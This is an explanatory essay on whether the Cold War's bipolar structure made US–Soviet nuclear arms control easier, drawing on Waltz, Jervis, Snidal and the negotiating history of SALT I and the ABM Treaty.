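# Bipolarity and the feasibility of US–Soviet arms control

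## What did Washington and Moscow agree, and was their world bipolar?

The United States and the Soviet Union, the two leading powers of the Cold War, limited their nuclear weapons through a series of negotiations and agreements. In 1963 they agreed to stop most kinds of nuclear test. In 1972 they capped their long-range missiles and gave up all but token defences against missiles. In 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of missile. Russia took over the Soviet Union's obligations after 1991. The last treaty in the series, New START, expired on 5 February 2026.

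Miller and Arbatov, in *The Rise and Decline of Global Nuclear Order?*, describe the years from 1945 to 1970 as a period of unmanaged competition, when money and technology were the only real constraints on either arsenal. The Soviet intervention in Czechoslovakia in 1968 delayed the first talks on long-range weapons, which did not open until November 1969.

Arms control means agreed limits on the number, type, testing or use of weapons. It differs from disarmament, which aims to abolish them. The 1987 treaty eliminated one type of missile but still counts as arms control, because both countries kept many thousands of other warheads.

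One explanation for the agreements is that only two governments had to consent. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, argued in 1979 that a world with two great powers is more stable than a world with several, partly because each has only one serious rival to watch. If Waltz was right, two powers might also find it easier to limit their arms. But at about the time of the agreements, the two nuclear forces became roughly equal, satellites let each side count the other's missiles, and domestic politics and leaders' beliefs shifted.

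### Deterrence and the weapons

The American strategist Bernard Brodie set out the basic logic of nuclear deterrence in an essay drafted late in 1945. No gain is worth a nuclear attack in return, so a state that can reliably retaliate should deter others from attacking it. This requires a second-strike capability, meaning that enough weapons must survive a surprise attack and then reach their targets. When both rivals have that capability, neither gains by firing first.

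Strategic weapons, meaning those with the range to reach the rival's homeland, came in three main forms. Bombers were the oldest and sat on airfields that a missile could hit at short notice. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) stood in hardened underground silos, which protected them only until the other side's missiles became accurate enough to hit a silo. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) were the hardest to destroy because an attacker had to find the submarine. Most early agreements counted silos, launch tubes and bombers, known as launchers or delivery vehicles, but not warheads.

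Two technologies threatened to upset deterrence. One was the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which tries to shoot down incoming missiles. Even a poor system is alarming, because although it could never stop a full attack, it might stop the few missiles the other side has left after a surprise strike. The obvious reply is to build more missiles, which in the 1960s cost much less than the interceptors needed to stop them.

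MIRVs, sets of warheads on one missile that can each be aimed at a different target, meant that an attacker could destroy more missiles than it used. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos. With one warhead per missile, an attacker must use at least one missile for every silo it destroys, so it cannot gain a lead. With three warheads per missile, 34 missiles carry 102 warheads, enough to aim one at every enemy silo and keep 66 missiles in reserve. This example overstates the attacker's advantage because real warheads miss and fail, but it shows why MIRVs made missiles in silos both more dangerous and more tempting to attack.

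The economist Thomas Schelling warned in 1960 that each side might strike only because it feared that the other, driven by the same fear, was about to strike. Miller and Arbatov note that the two militaries also targeted each other's nuclear forces, so every new missile on one side gave the other a new target and a reason to build more. Arms control therefore had to slow the buildup and restrict the kinds of weapons that made it advantageous to strike first.

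### The agreements

The table below lists the main nuclear agreements that both Washington and Moscow were party to. The dates and limits come from the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, and from *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control*, a Council on Foreign Relations timeline by Masters and Baumgartner. SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, INF for Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces, START for Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and SORT for Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty.

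| Year | Agreement | Main term | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty (with Britain) | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | No end date |
| 1968 | Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (open to all states) | States without nuclear weapons pledge not to acquire them | In force from 1970; permanent since 1995 |
| 1972 | ABM Treaty | Missile defences of token size only | US withdrew in 2002 |
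| 1972 | SALT I Interim Agreement | Five-year cap on missile launchers | Expired in 1977 |
| 1979 | SALT II | 2,250 delivery vehicles a side | Never entered into force |
| 1987 | INF Treaty | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | In force from 1988; US withdrew in 2019 |
| 1991 | START I | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery vehicles a side | In force from 1994; expired in 2009 |
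| 1991 | Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | Withdrawal of most short-range nuclear weapons | Parallel pledges, with no treaty |
| 1993 | START II | 3,000 to 3,500 deployed warheads a side | Never entered into force |
| 2002 | SORT (Moscow Treaty) | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads a side | In force from 2003; New START took its place in 2011 |
| 2010 | New START | 1,550 deployed warheads a side | In force from 2011; expired in 2026 |

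The two governments also made smaller deals to reduce the risk of accidental war. *Arms Control Agreements*, a list by the Federation of American Scientists, includes the hotline between the two capitals, rules for naval encounters and a system for notifying each other of missile launches.

### How scholars count great powers

In a bipolar world, two states are far stronger than all others, while in a multipolar world, three or more are of comparable strength. These definitions are hard to apply because scholars disagree about how to measure power and how much of it makes a great power. Lind (2024), a political scientist at Dartmouth College, starts from the list that historians and political scientists most often use. It has six great powers for 1950 to 1990: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Germany and China. Waltz counted two. The case for calling the Cold War bipolar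 therefore has to rest on the gap between the top two states and everyone else, rather than on the number of great powers.

*Bipolarity is Back*, by the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, sets two conditions for bipolarity. The two leading powers must be roughly equal, and they must be far ahead of all the others.

The result is clearest for nuclear weapons. In the next table, the 1970 warhead estimates come from CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, the 1965 and 1975 estimates from Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, and the test dates from the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*.

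| Country | First test | Warheads, 1965 | Warheads, 1970 | Warheads, 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 31,139 | 26,662 | 27,519 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 6,144 | 11,643 | 19,235 |
| Britain | 1952 | 271 | 280 | 500 |
| France | 1960 | 32 | 36 | 188 |
| China | 1964 | 5 | 75 | 180 |

In 1970 the two superpowers held about 99 percent of the world's warheads. The British figure used in this estimate may be too low, since Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, put the British peak in the 1970s at about 500, well above earlier estimates. Even with a higher British figure, the superpowers would still have held nearly all the warheads. It is less clear that the two were peers, because the Soviet Union had fewer than half as many warheads as the United States, though it was closing the gap fast.

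Military spending points the same way, though the figures are less reliable. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency put spending in 1970 at $379 for each American and $270 for each Soviet citizen, according to JTA's *Israel Has Highest Per Capita Spending for Defense*. With some 205 million Americans and 240 million Soviet citizens, that makes the Soviet total more than four-fifths of the American. Smith's *Laird Says Arms Agency Understates Soviet Data* (1970), in the New York Times, reported that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had accused the same agency of understating Soviet spending for 1967. Laird had a budget to defend, but if he was right, the two countries were even closer. A 1989 ranking in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Chart Page* has the Soviet Union at $303 billion and the United States at $296 billion, followed by France at $35 billion, Britain at $32 billion and China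 at $21 billion. The ranking dates from about two decades after SALT I, but it shows each superpower spending more than eight times as much as France, the next largest spender.

Economic output fits the bipolar picture less well. Soviet gross domestic product (GDP) was roughly 40 percent of American GDP in 1970, and by Lind's figures it never rose above about 44 percent. Lind argues that this was more than enough to compete with the United States. Since 1820, the median great power has had only 27 percent of the leading state's GDP, and such powers have still competed hard.

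GDP alone can overstate the power of a poor country with a large population, so some scholars multiply it by GDP per person. Soviet GDP per person peaked at 37 percent of the American level, so the Soviet Union could never have scored above about 16 percent of the United States on the combined measure. Japan scored 32 percent in 1980, so the Soviet Union was not the second economic pole by this measure. Japan was still not a superpower, because it spent only 6 percent as much as the United States on its armed forces. An older index, the Composite Index of National Capability, combines six indicators of population, industry and military strength, and it overstates Soviet and Chinese power. It shows the Soviet Union overtaking the United States in the 1970s and China almost level with the United States in the 1980s, which few scholars believe.

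The Cold War world can fairly be described as bipolar in arms, overwhelmingly so in nuclear arms, but lopsided in wealth. Lind makes a similar qualification in an interview, calling the contest bipolar "particularly in military terms". The military measure matters most for a study of nuclear treaties.

A bipolar world differs from a two-party negotiation. Three nuclear powers signed the test ban of 1963, when the world was bipolar. Washington and Moscow signed START II, SORT and New START by themselves, after the Soviet collapse had left what most scholars call a unipolar world, with one great power. Two-party treaties continued for decades after bipolarity ended, so bipolarity in Waltz's sense did not help produce these later ones. The fact that two countries owned nearly all the warheads may still have helped.

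### What "feasible" means, and how to test the claim

Judging whether an agreement was feasible means asking whether talks began, whether the parties signed a treaty, whether they ratified it so that it took effect, and whether it lasted. An attempt can fail at any of these stages. Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed on the outline of a START III treaty in 1997, but the talks never opened because they were to wait until START II was in force. Both countries signed START II and both legislatures approved it, but it never took effect because the Russian parliament attached conditions concerning missile defence that the US Senate did not act on.

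SALT II is harder to classify. The Senate never voted on it, so it was never ratified, but both governments promised to respect its limits, and President Ronald Reagan renounced them only in 1986. The agreements' durations also need careful interpretation. The SALT I Interim Agreement ran for its intended five years, while the ABM Treaty, which was meant to be permanent, ended after thirty. The warhead limit in SORT took effect and expired on the same day, 31 December 2012.

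These measures show whether governments could agree, not whether their agreements did much good. By Atomic Archive's figures, the Soviet stockpile doubled from 19,235 warheads in 1975 to 38,582 in 1985, while SALT limits applied on paper or in practice. The limits applied to launchers, and MIRVs let each launcher carry more warheads. Many observers hold that the early treaties merely recorded a levelling-off that would have happened anyway, but Miller and Arbatov think it plausible that deployments would have grown larger without the treaties. The dispute also matters for feasibility, because a treaty that requires its signatories to give up little is easier to sign.

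The claim about the number of parties can take four forms, and different evidence would count against each. The first is that arms control required having only two parties. One clear case of three or more powers limiting arms that mattered to them would refute this. The 1963 test ban doesn't quite qualify, because Britain's arsenal was so small beside the American and Soviet ones. The second is that having two parties was sufficient, in which case limits should have followed wherever two powers were far stronger than the rest. The 23-year gap between the first Soviet bomb test in 1949 and the first cap on long-range forces already counts against this version.

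A more modest claim is that having only two parties helped. This is harder to test because it allows exceptions in both directions, but it still has testable implications. Where the balance of forces, means of verification and domestic politics are similar, two powers should get further through the four steps than three or more, and the negotiators' records should show third countries hindering the talks. If the number of parties didn't matter, success and failure should instead follow changes in parity, satellite monitoring, domestic politics or leaders' ideas, and adding a third party to the talks would have changed neither the timing nor the terms.

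There has been only one pair of nuclear superpowers, and they reached about a dozen agreements, too few for statistical analysis. The most useful evidence comes from times when there were still two powers but something else changed, and from the rarer occasions when they could not ignore a third power.

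## Why might two powers agree more easily than three or more?

Kenneth Waltz's argument is mainly about war and deals with treaties only marginally. In *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, Waltz (1964) argued that two great powers are less likely to fight a major war than several are. *Theory of International Politics* (1979) made this argument part of structural realism, the theory that the number of great powers and the lack of a world government shape how states behave. Extending the argument to arms control takes further steps, and Waltz took only some of them.

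### The argument about war

Waltz argues in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) that when five powers are of similar strength, each depends on partners it can't control. In 1914, Germany had to follow if Austria-Hungary marched, because its ally's break-up would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. Russia likewise had to follow France, because a German victory over France would also have been a defeat for Russia. The superpowers did not depend on their allies in this way. When Britain and France attacked Egypt during the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States opposed them both and put heavy financial pressure on Britain, without endangering itself. A superpower could therefore choose its strategy with its main rival in mind and worry much less about pleasing its allies.

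When there are only two great powers, each also knows which rival to watch. In 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, could speak of Czechoslovakia as a faraway country that did not concern Britain. President Harry Truman could not treat the invasion of South Korea that way in 1950, because a communist gain anywhere looked like an American loss and no other great power was going to respond.

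Several powers are more likely than two to misjudge one another. A state that wants to expand can hope that its opponents will fail to unite, and Waltz thinks that German leaders held this hope before both world wars. Two rivals can't make that mistake, but they tend to overreact. Waltz considers overreaction the lesser evil, since at worst it leads to limited wars and wastes "money for unnecessary arms". This makes it awkward to use his theory to explain arms control, because the typical fault he finds in two rival powers is that they build too many weapons.

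The last part of the argument is that each superpower watched the other constantly and geared its policy to the other's. Moscow tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, Washington answered with economic aid and a military alliance, and Moscow then organised its own bloc. Waltz argues that this constant attention made both countries cautious in the crises that mattered most, although neither had much experience of world politics. Their economies were also largely separate, which gave them less to quarrel about.

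### From war to treaties

A government can be determined to avoid war and still want more missiles, so the wish to avoid war does not by itself explain why rivals would want limits. In his 1991 essay *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis traces arms control theory to the idea that enemies almost always share some military interests. Both sides would lose a nuclear war, so both gain if neither is tempted to strike first. This gives rivals a reason to negotiate, however many of them there are.

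Bipolarity might then help the superpowers act on that shared interest. Neither needed an ally's signature on a treaty that limited its own forces. No other country's arsenal was large enough to upset a balance between them, so a cap on their missiles covered nearly all the missiles that mattered.

Enforcement is also simpler between two powers. If two countries have a treaty and one cheats, the other knows who did it and can respond by building more weapons. With three, that response also threatens the country that kept its word, which may then start building as well. Each of the three may also hope that another will do the expensive work of monitoring compliance and protesting violations, whereas two rivals have no one else to rely on for this.

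A long future together discourages cheating, since the other side can retaliate for years. But it can also delay a treaty, because each country has more reason to hold out for better terms if they will bind both for decades. Two patient rivals could race for a long time while each waited for the other to give way, which would fit the long delay before 1972.

In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz argues that great powers are more likely to take on common tasks when there are fewer of them and the gap in power between them and other states is wider. By 1988 he expected competition in a bipolar world to be "keen, yet manageable". This allows for treaties but doesn't predict them, since rivals can also manage competition through caution and private warnings.

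Waltz argued that arms limits depend on the kind of weapon. Conventional weapons are relative, because an army is only as good as the one it faces, while nuclear weapons are absolute. Once a state can retaliate after any attack, extra nuclear weapons make it no safer and put its rival in no more danger. It can then stop building, provided that the rival can't acquire the means to destroy its forces in a first strike. On this reasoning, a treaty should be easy to sign but not very important.

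Yet both countries kept building up their arms. Waltz called this a puzzle that only the two superpowers' domestic affairs could explain. This is a large concession from a theorist who explains so much by the number of great powers. If causes inside the two countries drove the build-up, the number of great powers can't by itself explain why they later agreed to restrain it.

### What each added pair costs

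Writers usually show why larger groups find it harder to agree by counting the pairs of parties. Among n parties there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, because each party can pair with n−1 others and multiplying n by n−1 counts every pair twice. Waltz's 1979 book gives the same formula in a passage on why bargaining is easier in small groups. Two parties make one pair, three make three, and five make ten. Each new party forms a pair with every existing one, so the third adds two pairs and the fifth adds four.

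Each pair of powers has to agree on an acceptable ratio of forces and on which weapons count towards it, and the answers can differ between pairs. A missile in Siberia with a range of 3,000 kilometres threatens China but not most of the United States, so Beijing would want to limit a weapon that Washington might be content to ignore. A concession that settles one pair's dispute can also reopen another's. If Washington lets Moscow keep more missiles to deter China, Beijing may demand more for itself.

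The number of checks grows at the same rate. Each member of a pair has to watch the other, so n powers need n(n−1) one-way checks. Ratification is a separate hurdle that depends on the number of governments rather than pairs. For illustration, the table assumes that each government has an 80 percent chance of ratifying a treaty and that no decision affects another.

| Parties | Pairs | One-way checks | Chance that all ratify |
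|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 51% |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 33% |

Waltz also argues in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that uncertainty about relative strength multiplies as the number of powers grows, and that the strength and unity of coalitions are hard to estimate. A negotiator facing two rivals instead of one must judge a second arsenal and whether the two rivals would fight together.

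The number of pairs overstates the difficulty, though. One satellite can photograph several countries, allies can negotiate as a bloc, and a single text can bind everyone. The Nonproliferation Treaty has about 190 parties, and therefore about 18,000 pairs, but it did not require a separate bargain for each pair. Most of its members also had no nuclear weapons to give up. The number of pairs is something like an upper limit on the work involved, and it fits best when every party has a large arsenal and distrusts all the others.

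With three parties, an acceptable bargain may not exist. In the standard theory of bargaining and war, two well-informed states that can trust each other's promises always have some settlement that both prefer to fighting, because war destroys lives and resources. Gallop (2016), in *More Dangerous Than Dyads*, shows that this result depends on there being exactly two states. In a three-player version of the model, war can break out even when everyone is fully informed and can keep promises.

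One reason two powers may agree more easily than three or more is that two cannot form a coalition against a third. Suppose two equally strong states dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. Each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 50 minus 10, or 40. Both would therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40.

If a third state of equal strength is added, and any two can join forces to defeat the other and take everything, the two winners have 80 between them after the war's losses. A peaceful settlement is safe only if every pair already holds at least 80, so the three pairs' holdings must add up to at least 240. But each state belongs to two pairs, so those holdings add up to only twice the total of 100, or 200. Whatever the split, some pair would do better by attacking.

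Gallop's model describes war over territory, which differs from arms treaties in important ways. Two nuclear powers could not safely gang up on a third that could still retaliate. Even so, the model supports the two-party claim better than the count of pairs does, because more pairs make an agreement slower and more expensive, while unstable coalitions can make one impossible.

### The fear that a rival will gain more

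The same theory of rivalry also provides an argument against the two-party claim. States may care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain from an agreement compared with a rival. A treaty that makes both countries safer may still fail if one of them fears falling behind. Waltz observed that when two powers compete, each easily sees the other's gain as its own loss, so this fear should be worst when there are only two.

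Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, concluded that the fear of another state gaining more hinders cooperation between two states but matters much less with more than two. It also matters less when the states had no strong incentive to cheat in the first place.

The arithmetic below is simpler than Snidal's model but shows the main idea. Suppose a treaty would be worth 3 to country A and 5 to country B, in some unit of security, and that each cares only about its own gain minus the average gain of the other countries. A third country, C, either doesn't exist, stays outside the treaty and gains nothing, or joins and gains 4.

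| Situation | A's relative gain | B's relative gain | C's relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A and B exist | −2 | +2 | – |
| C exists but stays outside | +0.5 | +3.5 | −4 |
| C joins and gains 4 | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |

Suppose countries A and B care only about relative gains, and a proposed treaty would benefit B more than A. If they are the only two countries, A refuses. Changing the terms wouldn't help, because one country's relative gain is always the other's loss, and an equal split gives neither a relative gain. If a third country, C, stays outside the treaty, A accepts the same terms, because it falls behind B but pulls ahead of C. If C joins, A is behind again, though by less than when there were only two countries.

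A third country makes a deal between the other two more attractive if they leave it out, but adds less to the appeal of a treaty that all three sign. The Nonproliferation Treaty fits this logic fairly well, since the superpowers kept their own arsenals while most other countries promised never to build any. In Waltz's bipolar world, however, the superpowers were far stronger than every other country, so gains over a third country would have mattered little when they bargained over their own missiles. They were close to the two-country case, where the fear that the other side will gain more is strongest.

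Scholars dispute how far Snidal's result holds. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Joseph Grieco objected that Snidal's choice of assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, changes two of those assumptions, arguing that states compare percentage gains and that new states usually appear when an existing one breaks up. If a country with 100 units of power and a country with 50 each gain 5, the first grows by 5 percent and the second by 10 percent, so the larger country may object to an equal deal. Under these assumptions, the fear of relative losses can continue to hinder cooperation as the number of states rises.

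The examples also assume that governments care only about their relative position. If A gave equal weight to its own gain of 3, it would sign in all the situations above. Waltz's point about absolute weapons also suggests less fear of relative gains, because a country that can retaliate whatever happens has little reason to mind if its rival saves more money or keeps a few more missiles. The fear should return if one side seems close to a successful first strike, or if a missile defence might stop the other's retaliation. Whether relative gains block a nuclear treaty therefore depends heavily on the kind of weapons and on whether governments believe their forces would survive.

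### Is a two-power world stable at all?

The claim about treaties is appealing largely because of the claim about war, which scholars disputed from the start. In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, published in 1964, the same year as Waltz's essay, Deutsch and Singer argued that more powers make for more stability. Like Waltz, they reasoned from the number of possible relationships. Waltz thought more relationships complicated matters, but Deutsch and Singer thought they gave each country more chances to deal with others and made it less preoccupied with any one of them. When there are only two powers, each can give the other all its attention. If five powers each divide their attention evenly, each rival gets a quarter of it, which leaves less attention to sustain a quarrel between any two.

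A government that focuses on only one enemy may notice each new missile and want to match it, but it may also learn that enemy's forces in detail and have the experts to negotiate about them. Deutsch and Singer could therefore be right that two powers race harder, even if two powers also find it easier to negotiate.

Two years later the American political scientist Richard Rosecrance criticized both bipolarity and multipolarity. He argued that in a strictly bipolar world, two powers bent on expansion would drive each other into spirals of hostility, with no room for détente, a relaxation of tension. A world of several powers would have fewer arms races but more conflicts, with outcomes that were harder to predict. Rosecrance preferred a mixture of the two systems. The agreements of 1972 count against the idea that bipolarity rules out détente, though the tens of thousands of warheads the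 superpowers built are consistent with the worry about arms races.

Dale Copeland, another American political scientist, raised a more basic problem in 1996. Scholars had come to accept that bipolar systems are more stable largely because of one prominent case, the Cold War. A single long peace between two powers can't show that having only two powers caused it. Older rivalries offer little support for the idea, since Athens and Sparta fought a ruinous war, as did Rome and Carthage. Those wars don't prove that bipolarity is dangerous either, because neither pair had nuclear weapons and historians can argue about whether those systems were truly bipolar.

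Even scholars who think bipolarity promotes stability cite other causes of it. In *Back to the Future* (1990), the realist John Mearsheimer credits Europe's long peace to bipolarity, rough military equality between the superpowers, and large nuclear arsenals. He concedes that nobody can say precisely how much each contributed. All three were present for much of the Cold War, so the European record alone can't separate their effects. The same problem affects arms control. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, they were the only two superpowers, they were approaching parity, and each could retaliate after a nuclear attack.

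Waltz moved in this direction too. In 1988 Waltz found it "difficult" to believe that bipolarity alone had kept the peace, given how deeply the two sides distrusted each other. In earlier times, Waltz thought, one of their crises might well have led to war, and nuclear weapons were the other great force that prevented it. In Waltz's theory nuclear weapons belong to the states that own them and are not part of the international structure, so this explanation doesn't depend on how many great powers there are. (Critics such as Richard Ned Lebow went further and held that the end of the Cold War discredited realism itself.)

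This revision weakens the two-party claim but does not refute it. If the ability to retaliate makes restraint safe, three or four nuclear powers could in principle also restrain themselves. Agreeing on numbers would be harder, since each might want enough weapons to face the others combined.

### What helps rivals cooperate, however many they are

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asks what makes cooperation possible when no world government can enforce a promise. The security dilemma is that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. For instance, Britain needed a strong navy to protect its trade, but the same navy could threaten any country with a coast.

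Jervis uses two simple games. In one, the Stag Hunt, hunters will eat well if they all help to trap a stag, but if one leaves to catch a rabbit, the others get nothing. All of them prefer the stag, but a hunter may still leave out of fear that someone else will. A larger group makes cooperation harder in this game because it contains more people who might leave.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is harsher because each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates, and worst by cooperating while the other cheats. If they play once, both cheat, although both would do better if both cooperated. If they expect to keep playing, cooperation becomes possible. It is more likely when it brings greater benefits, when cheating brings smaller ones, and when each player expects the other to cooperate.

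In discussing arms agreements, Jervis focuses on how much a state would suffer if its rival cheated. The best situation is one in which cheating would do a state little harm but the collapse of the agreement would, over time, do it great harm. Nuclear weapons can create this situation. Fifty hidden missiles would be a grave threat to a country that kept all its bombers on a few airfields, but a far smaller one to a country with missile submarines hidden at sea. The second country could wait, investigate and rebuild without risking defeat in the meantime. Both countries would still have a strong reason to keep the treaty, because the alternative is an expensive arms race and a greater danger of war.

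None of this requires exactly two powers, but bipolarity may have helped indirectly by leaving the negotiations to two countries large enough to survive a mistake. Large states can survive losses that would ruin small ones, and Jervis expects a world of large states to suffer less from mutual fear. Waltz notes that great powers tend to be larger when there are fewer of them.

By 1991 Jervis was mainly emphasizing factors other than the number of powers. Scholars had spent years asking whether two powers or several were more likely to fight, but arms control specialists set the question aside because no government could change the number of powers by policy. They looked for things governments could change, such as how easily a surprise attack could destroy a missile force. They also usually imagined two interchangeable opponents, so their theory assumed the number of parties without testing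 whether it mattered.

Jervis attributed the then-recent success of arms control less to technology, clever ideas or shifts in the balance of power than to changes inside the Soviet Union. Obstacles that had seemed enormous under Leonid Brezhnev disappeared under Mikhail Gorbachev. There were two superpowers under both leaders, so bipolarity can't explain why the obstacles disappeared, though it may have made agreement easier throughout.

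## How were SALT I and the ABM Treaty reached?

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969 and alternated between there and Vienna for two and a half years. On 26 May 1972, in Moscow, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, known together as SALT I. There were two parties throughout, so their number can't explain why the talks stalled in 1970 and recovered in 1971. The negotiating record shows that having only two parties made some of the work easier but made no difference to the rest.

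### Two forces that did not match

By 1969 the American force had stopped growing in numbers. The Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016) puts it at 1,054 ICBMs, 656 SLBMs and 576 bombers. Soviet ICBMs rose from about 1,000 to about 1,500 during the talks, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The largest, the SS-9, could carry such a heavy payload that American planners feared it could destroy their missile silos.

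The United States led in technology. It was about to put MIRVs on its existing missiles and was planning a much larger defence than the single Soviet ABM system around Moscow. Garrity and Mahan explain in *Nixon and Arms Control* that this plan, called Safeguard, allowed for up to 12 sites. The first would protect missile silos and later ones would protect cities, partly against a future Chinese force.

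Each government therefore had a programme that the other wanted to stop, and because each had only one rival, they could trade limits on American defences for limits on Soviet missiles. But they could not agree on which weapons to count. Soviet negotiators wanted to include every American weapon that could reach Soviet territory, which would have added hundreds of aircraft at bases in Europe and on carriers. The Americans answered that these "forward-based" aircraft were there to defend allies, and that the Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe were not being negotiated either. Having only two parties did not help, because these weapons were meant to defend or threaten countries outside the talks. Any limit on the aircraft would have meant bargaining over NATO's defence without most of its members present.

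### An offer that Moscow accepted

In April 1970 the Americans proposed, among other options, that each side might defend only its capital. In *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, a collection of declassified documents, Burr (2001) suggests that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, probably expected the Soviets to refuse, which would have helped them ask Congress for more Safeguard sites. The Soviet delegation liked the idea, which was awkward because the Senate had approved Safeguard's first stage in August 1969 only on the vice-president's casting vote. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird worried that if news of the Soviet response leaked, Congress would refuse to pay for more sites. Kissinger said the next year that he couldn't understand how his own side had come to accept a capitals-only deal.

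The White House then tried to match its negotiating position to its budget request. In March 1971 the American delegation proposed that the United States have four sites to protect its missile fields and that the Soviet Union keep its one site at Moscow. Nixon knew that his negotiators thought this hopeless, and the Soviet delegates found it absurd. The Americans later proposed three sites and then two.

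The talks on offensive weapons were also stuck. In August 1970 the Americans had suggested a ceiling of 1,900 missile launchers and bombers for each side, but the dispute over forward-based aircraft remained. In December the Soviets formally proposed limiting missile defences first and leaving offensive weapons for later.

Some American officials agreed with this order. They argued that once both sides had given up large defences, neither would need more missiles to get through them. Nixon and Kissinger refused because Safeguard was their main bargaining chip. They thought that if they gave it up first, the Soviet Union would have little reason to stop building ICBMs.

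### The private channel and the compromise of May 1971

On 9 January 1971 Kissinger took the matter to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* is Kissinger's own note of the meeting. He offered an agreement on defences if Moscow would start no new land-based missiles until the two sides had a formal agreement on offensive weapons. The offer left submarines for later. Neither the secretary of state, William Rogers, nor the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, knew about it.

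Dobrynin returned later that month with questions, which Kissinger recorded in a second memorandum, also published by the Office of the Historian. Dobrynin asked whether the freeze would cover the quality of missiles as well as their number. Kissinger said it would cover only numbers, because nobody could verify a freeze on quality. Dobrynin called forward-based aircraft the major problem, and Kissinger suggested handling them through a tacit understanding for the time being, which moved the hardest dispute out of the agreement.

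The two sides still had to settle the order of the talks. In a note reproduced by the Office of the Historian, the Soviets accepted a freeze in principle but put off discussing its details until after an ABM agreement. In the margin, Kissinger drafted a version in which they would finish both discussions simultaneously. He and Dobrynin argued about that word into mid-May, as Garrity and Mahan show from Nixon's secret tape recordings. Dobrynin did not want to go back to the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's ruling committee, to change the wording of a letter. Kissinger settled for memoranda that set out the American understanding.

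On 20 May 1971 both governments announced that they would concentrate that year on an agreement to limit ABM systems and that, "together with" concluding it, they would agree on certain measures to limit offensive weapons. Moscow got a separate and more detailed agreement on ABM systems, while Washington got a missile freeze, though simpler than it had wanted, and a promise that neither agreement would come without the other. The wording was ambiguous, and within days Soviet delegates in Vienna were saying that work on the freeze could begin only when the ABM agreement was complete.

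The private channel worked partly because Kissinger had only one other government to persuade. One ambassador could carry an offer and bring back an answer, and few people had to keep the secret. With a third power involved, Kissinger would have needed a second channel and consistent terms in both.

Even with only two governments involved, the private and formal talks interfered with each other. Early in May the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, mentioned an outdated version of the deal to Smith in Vienna. Kissinger, who feared Smith's delegation would take the credit, accused Dobrynin of bad faith. Kissinger had also rather casually accepted Dobrynin's attempt to leave submarine missiles out of the freeze, and American negotiators spent much of the next year trying to get them back in.

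The Soviet side was divided too. Dobrynin told Kissinger that the political leaders found a Moscow–Washington arrangement easiest, but the military had begun to study an alternative. According to Burr, two Soviet negotiators secretly wore recording devices to informal meetings so the Soviet military could check that they had given nothing away.

### Why limiting defence can slow an offensive race

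An example shows why the two subjects belonged together. Suppose country B expects to lose half its warheads in a surprise attack by country A, and believes it must be able to land 150 warheads in reply to deter such an attack. If A has no defences, B needs 300 warheads, since 150 will survive and all of them will arrive.

Now suppose A builds I interceptors, and B cautiously assumes that each will stop one warhead. B then needs 150 + I surviving warheads to land 150. Because only half its force survives, B has to build 2 × (150 + I) warheads, which is two more for every interceptor A builds.

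| A's interceptors | Warheads B must have left after an attack | Warheads B must build |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 300 |
| 100 | 250 | 500 |
| 200 | 350 | 700 |
| 1,000 | 1,150 | 2,300 |

If A built 1,000 interceptors, B would have a reason to build 2,000 extra warheads. These would look to A like preparation for a first strike, so A might add missiles or more interceptors, and B would have to respond again. A limit of 200 interceptors would stop this cycle early.

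Real interceptors sometimes miss, and if each had only an even chance of stopping a warhead, B would need 1,300 warheads against 1,000 interceptors. But B can't be sure how well an untried system will work, and it has to start building years before it finds out.

Moscow's missile defences show why a small system achieves little against a superpower. In August 1970 CIA analysts noted that the Soviet Union had scaled back its plans for defending the city, probably because it realised that an attacker could saturate the system or exhaust its interceptors.

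B can easily work out how many warheads it needs because the number depends on only one country's defences. If A built interceptors against a third country, B would have to add warheads to get past those as well, even if A had no hostile intentions toward B.

Kissinger defended the ABM Treaty in June 1972 by telling members of Congress that limits on defence reduced the incentive to deploy more offensive weapons. In May 1969, however, he had advised Nixon that a ban on ABM systems was probably against American interests because it would make Soviet retaliation more destructive, and a president who feared greater retaliation might be less resolute in a crisis.

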